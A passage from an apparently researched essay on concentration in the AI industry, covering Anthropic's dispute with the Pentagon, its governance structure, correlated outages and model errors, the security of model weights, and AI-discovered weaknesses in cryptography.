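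Property rights protect a company's decisions, good or bad. The right that let Anthropic refuse to support mass surveillance would also let another developer sell surveillance tools to any police force, unless a law prohibited the sale. Ball's argument is therefore a good defence against the government's punishment, but it gives the public no say over which limits a company chooses.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, would leave the decision to legislators. They argue that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, the law should restrict what the military may do, and that if people object to the government forcing companies to give in, they should strengthen the legal protections in government purchasing. Schneier and Sanders expect the Pentagon to seek the greatest fighting capability the law allows and Anthropic to seek its customers'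 confidence, and they trust neither to act in the public interest.

Unlike Anthropic's contract, a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Because the military could turn to other suppliers, Anthropic's refusal protected nobody from surveillance. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, its limits might have held, or the government might have carried out its threat to compel the company. Having several developers is therefore a weak safeguard against abuse by a government, unless all of them refuse or the law forbids the use.

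The proposal also depends on Congress, and a gap in the law can last for years. Until Congress closes it, "all lawful uses" includes any use that legislators failed to foresee. Contract limits can help in the meantime, much as a privateer's instructions filled in details that Congress had left to the president. But an official wrote those instructions, and the private captain followed them.

### Who controls Anthropic

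Anthropic's limits on military use depend on who runs the company. It filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune reported that the proposed structure would give public shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share held by a company of their own.

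All other shareholders together would therefore have 49.9% of the votes and could not outvote the founders. If the founders' holding company decides by simple majority, four people could settle most of the questions that shareholders vote on. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this would not reduce their votes. Their control ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Such arrangements are common in technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has long controlled most of the votes at Meta with a small minority of its shares.

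There is a reasonable case for this structure. In February, ordinary investors might have pressed Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms, because so much revenue was at stake. Founders who cannot be outvoted can refuse such terms. But the same votes would protect them if they later dropped both limits, or offered their best model to one ministry on secret terms. Outside shareholders could sell their shares or sue, and customers could leave, but neither could replace the directors.

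The trust could remove the chief executive, and its trustees would not profit directly from the company's share price. This divides power between two small groups, somewhat as a ruler might divide it between rival security forces. A plot by the founders would be harder if the trustees were willing to use their power. But they would need to learn of the plot in time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the people they are supposed to check. The trust's power has no end date, but amendments to the company's rules could reduce it.

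## Whether concentration makes failures and attacks worse

A company that never abuses its power can still have an outage, sell a faulty model or lose its best model to thieves. If most hospitals and banks depend on that company, they all suffer at once. The company is then a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. Spreading customers across several companies avoids this only if the companies fail at different times.

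### Ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals in a region each lose their AI system on 1% of days. Each hospital loses an average of 3.65 days a year, so the region loses 36.5 hospital-days, however many providers the hospitals use. If all ten use one provider, those days coincide, and on three or four days a year no hospital in the region has working AI. If they use ten providers that fail independently, the chance that all ten are down on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion.

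Small failures are more common with ten independent providers, though. At least one hospital is down on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of days. This may not matter much if patients can go to another hospital. If the region can cope with two hospitals down but not three, outages would exceed that limit about once in 24 years with ten independent providers and several times a year with one shared provider.

Full independence is unrealistic because providers may rent servers from the same cloud company, buy the same chips or copy the same open-source code. Suppose a shared cause of this kind stops all ten providers on 0.1% of days, which makes up a tenth of each provider's failures:

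| Arrangement | At least one hospital down | At least three down | All ten down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared provider | 1% of days | 1% | 1% |
| Ten providers with some shared causes | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| Ten independent providers | 9.6% | 0.01% | Almost never |

The shared cause makes a total failure far more likely than if providers failed independently, but still only a tenth as likely as with one provider.

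A dangerous model is less likely to be stolen when there are fewer providers. As with catastrophic misuse, one failure is enough to cause the harm, so the risk grows with the number of developers that hold a copy.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The computers crashed, and staff had to repair each one by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the failure disrupted banks and emergency services. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. Similarly, a failure at an AI provider with a small market share could do as much damage if its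 customers included most power companies.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet addresses of American hospitals and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232, or 34%. At least 239 of the 1,098 affected services dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but 7.8% were down for more than 48 hours. The internet scans couldn't show whether staff found a way to work without a service. Little of the disruption was coincidental. One type of connection for exchanging patient records failed 128 times on the day of the outage, compared with an average of 6 times a day over the previous two weeks.

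CrowdStrike could have limited the damage without losing any customers to a competitor. If it had sent the update to 1% of the machines first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. AI developers can release new models in stages too. But staged release also delays urgent security fixes, leaving most customers exposed for longer.

### Harm from a shared algorithm that works

A shared system can do harm even when nothing breaks. Computer scientists call widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that plant a single crop and can lose it all to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who hire from the same applicants. Each can use its own recruiter or a common algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. If both use the algorithm, the employer who hires second has to take the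 algorithm's next choice, whereas a separate recruiter would give that employer an independent assessment of the remaining applicants.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, a shared hiring algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two employers prefers to use it whatever the other does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm there does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare.

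Average welfare can hide harm to particular people. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, 1% of good applicants cannot borrow from either when the lenders' errors are independent, but 10% cannot when the errors are identical. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this effect by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent, which gives 10 for the lenders with identical errors. They found that training systems on the same data reliably made those systems fail the same people.

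Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects. The systems' mistakes overlapped less when developers retrained the whole model for their task than when they trained only a simple final layer. Companies that adapt the same model will therefore not necessarily all make the same mistakes, though these experiments used much smaller models than today's.

### How often different models make the same mistake

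Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

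Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent models a group of models is equivalent to. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 people, so some of the 51 questions may have been ambiguous.

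If the correlation stayed at 0.39, 500 models would provide as much independent judgement as about 2.6 independent ones, and five would provide as much as 2. Going from 500 developers to five would therefore lose less than a quarter of the independent judgement, while going from five to one would lose half of what remained. On other tasks, having three companies instead of one may add little independent judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people.

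A regulator who compares models only two at a time could also badly underestimate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the share expected from the correlations between pairs. The estimate depends on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

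The newest measurement, in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026), tests a common safeguard in which one model checks another. The researchers had pairs of open-weight models judge the same claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Choosing the second model from a different family cut the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts, it rose slightly instead of falling.

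Diversity may be more useful when errors are rare. If two models each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). If each model misreads 1% of medical scans, both misread the same scan 0.37% of the time with a correlation of 0.36, and 0.27% of the time with a correlation of 0.26. The more diverse pair shares about a quarter fewer errors, but still 27 times as many as a pair with independent errors would.

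These studies measure wrong answers, which have different causes from outages. Models from two companies with separate data centres can stay online independently and still give a doctor the same bad advice. Two copies of one model in separate data centres are also unlikely to lose power together, but they share all of the model's flaws. Having several developers therefore protects a hospital better against outages than against wrong answers.

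### Large providers as guards and as targets

Large providers may fail less often because they can afford spare data centres and overnight engineers. If the shared provider in the hospital example failed on 0.1% of days instead of 1%, all ten hospitals would be down together about once in 1,000 days. That is as often as with ten small providers that share some causes of failure, but the region would lose only a tenth as many hospital-days overall, so the large provider would be the better choice.

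A hospital can also get most of the benefit of diversity from two providers. If each is down on 1% of days, independently of the other, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. The hospital has to be able to switch quickly, which means paying for a second system and training staff to use it. With five developers in the market, customers can still have a backup, as long as the five don't all depend on one cloud company.

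Central control also makes repairs faster. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can correct a flaw for every customer at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model depends on users to install the new version. But the developer can spread a fault just as quickly, as CrowdStrike did, and a government order can cut off every customer, as one did in June 2026.

A model's weights, or trained parameters, are easier to guard when few people hold them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights. They recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. They also defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. They thought no developer could yet reach that level, and a start-up is even less likely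 to reach it than Google.

Large providers attract attackers, however. Suppose a break-in costs a criminal group the same at any provider, and is worth attempting at a small one if the chance of success is at least 10%. At a provider with ten times as many customers to extort, a 1% chance is enough, so the large provider has to be much more secure just to discourage the same criminals.

Some large companies neglect even basic security. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processed payments for much of the American health system. They used stolen login details to enter a system that did not require a second proof of identity, a check the company could easily have afforded. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country could not process claims, and its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million.

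### Early access for a few or tools for many

In the Lawfare article *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support restrictions such as Project Glasswing but compare them to a quarantine, which gives people time to prepare without curing the disease. China's early lockdowns kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but too few elderly people had been vaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the lockdowns ended.

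Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals, water companies and ports, which run critical systems but spend too little on security. Giving them a model would not be enough, because they need staff who can supervise it without interrupting their services. The CrowdStrike outage showed that a hospital has good reason to test an update before installing it, so it may not install even a finished fix for months.

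They propose a government programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. It would first help power, water, transport, communications and software that many industries share. Developers and security companies would turn models into specialised tools and test them on digital copies of real control systems. Engineers would then work with local staff to install the tools. An existing American programme is spending more than $40 million on software to find and repair flaws in hospital systems. Under this approach, a few organisations could keep the most capable model for a time while many received the protection it made possible.

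Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more suspicious of central control. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, especially those that work without an authority to decide who deserves protection. Examples include software whose security anyone can check and air filters that remove viruses. A filter in a school protects the people there no matter who made the virus, and it doesn't help the attacker.

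Buterin's argument is stronger for repaired software and other products of AI that finds software flaws than for the AI itself, which also helps attackers. In a 2025 follow-up, he accepted that a delay might be necessary in an emergency. He suggested building chips so that international bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. These bodies would have to authorise all the chips or none, so they could not keep one company running while its competitors stopped. The cut would slow everyone's AI, including the defenders', but would not give anyone exclusive access.

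### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and told the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers.

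The secrecy made the danger hard for others to judge. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to the new encryption, and a separate government statement had played down the threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. But publishing the method would have helped anyone able to carry out the attack while most organisations had not yet changed their encryption.

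Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She also credits the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open testing by outsiders. She has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but the evidence supports her. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and different models may tend to make the same discoveries if they tend to make the same mistakes.

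### How long a head start must last

A head start has to last until the slowest important defender has fixed its systems. Suppose it takes four months to find a flaw and write a fix, and a hospital needs another six to test and install it. If attackers get a similar model after eight months, roughly the delay Ee and Kraprayoon expect for open-weight models, the hospital is exposed for two months.

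Replacing encryption takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Google's target is 2029 and that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. A head start of eight months from December 2026 would give the two AI companies enough time to finish, but would end years before the federal deadline. Part of that head start may already have passed, because the companies have not revealed exactly when they made the discoveries.

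Changing to new encryption does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could read later if they learned how to break the encryption (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The old encryption must therefore stay unbroken for the time the change takes plus the time the messages must stay secret. For an agency that finishes in four years and has to keep its files secret for ten, that is 14 years.

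No restriction on AI models is likely to last that long. Changing encryption earlier still helps, because it protects every message sent afterwards. A hospital that switches in 2028 instead of 2030 protects two more years of patient records, even if the method of breaking the old encryption eventually becomes public.
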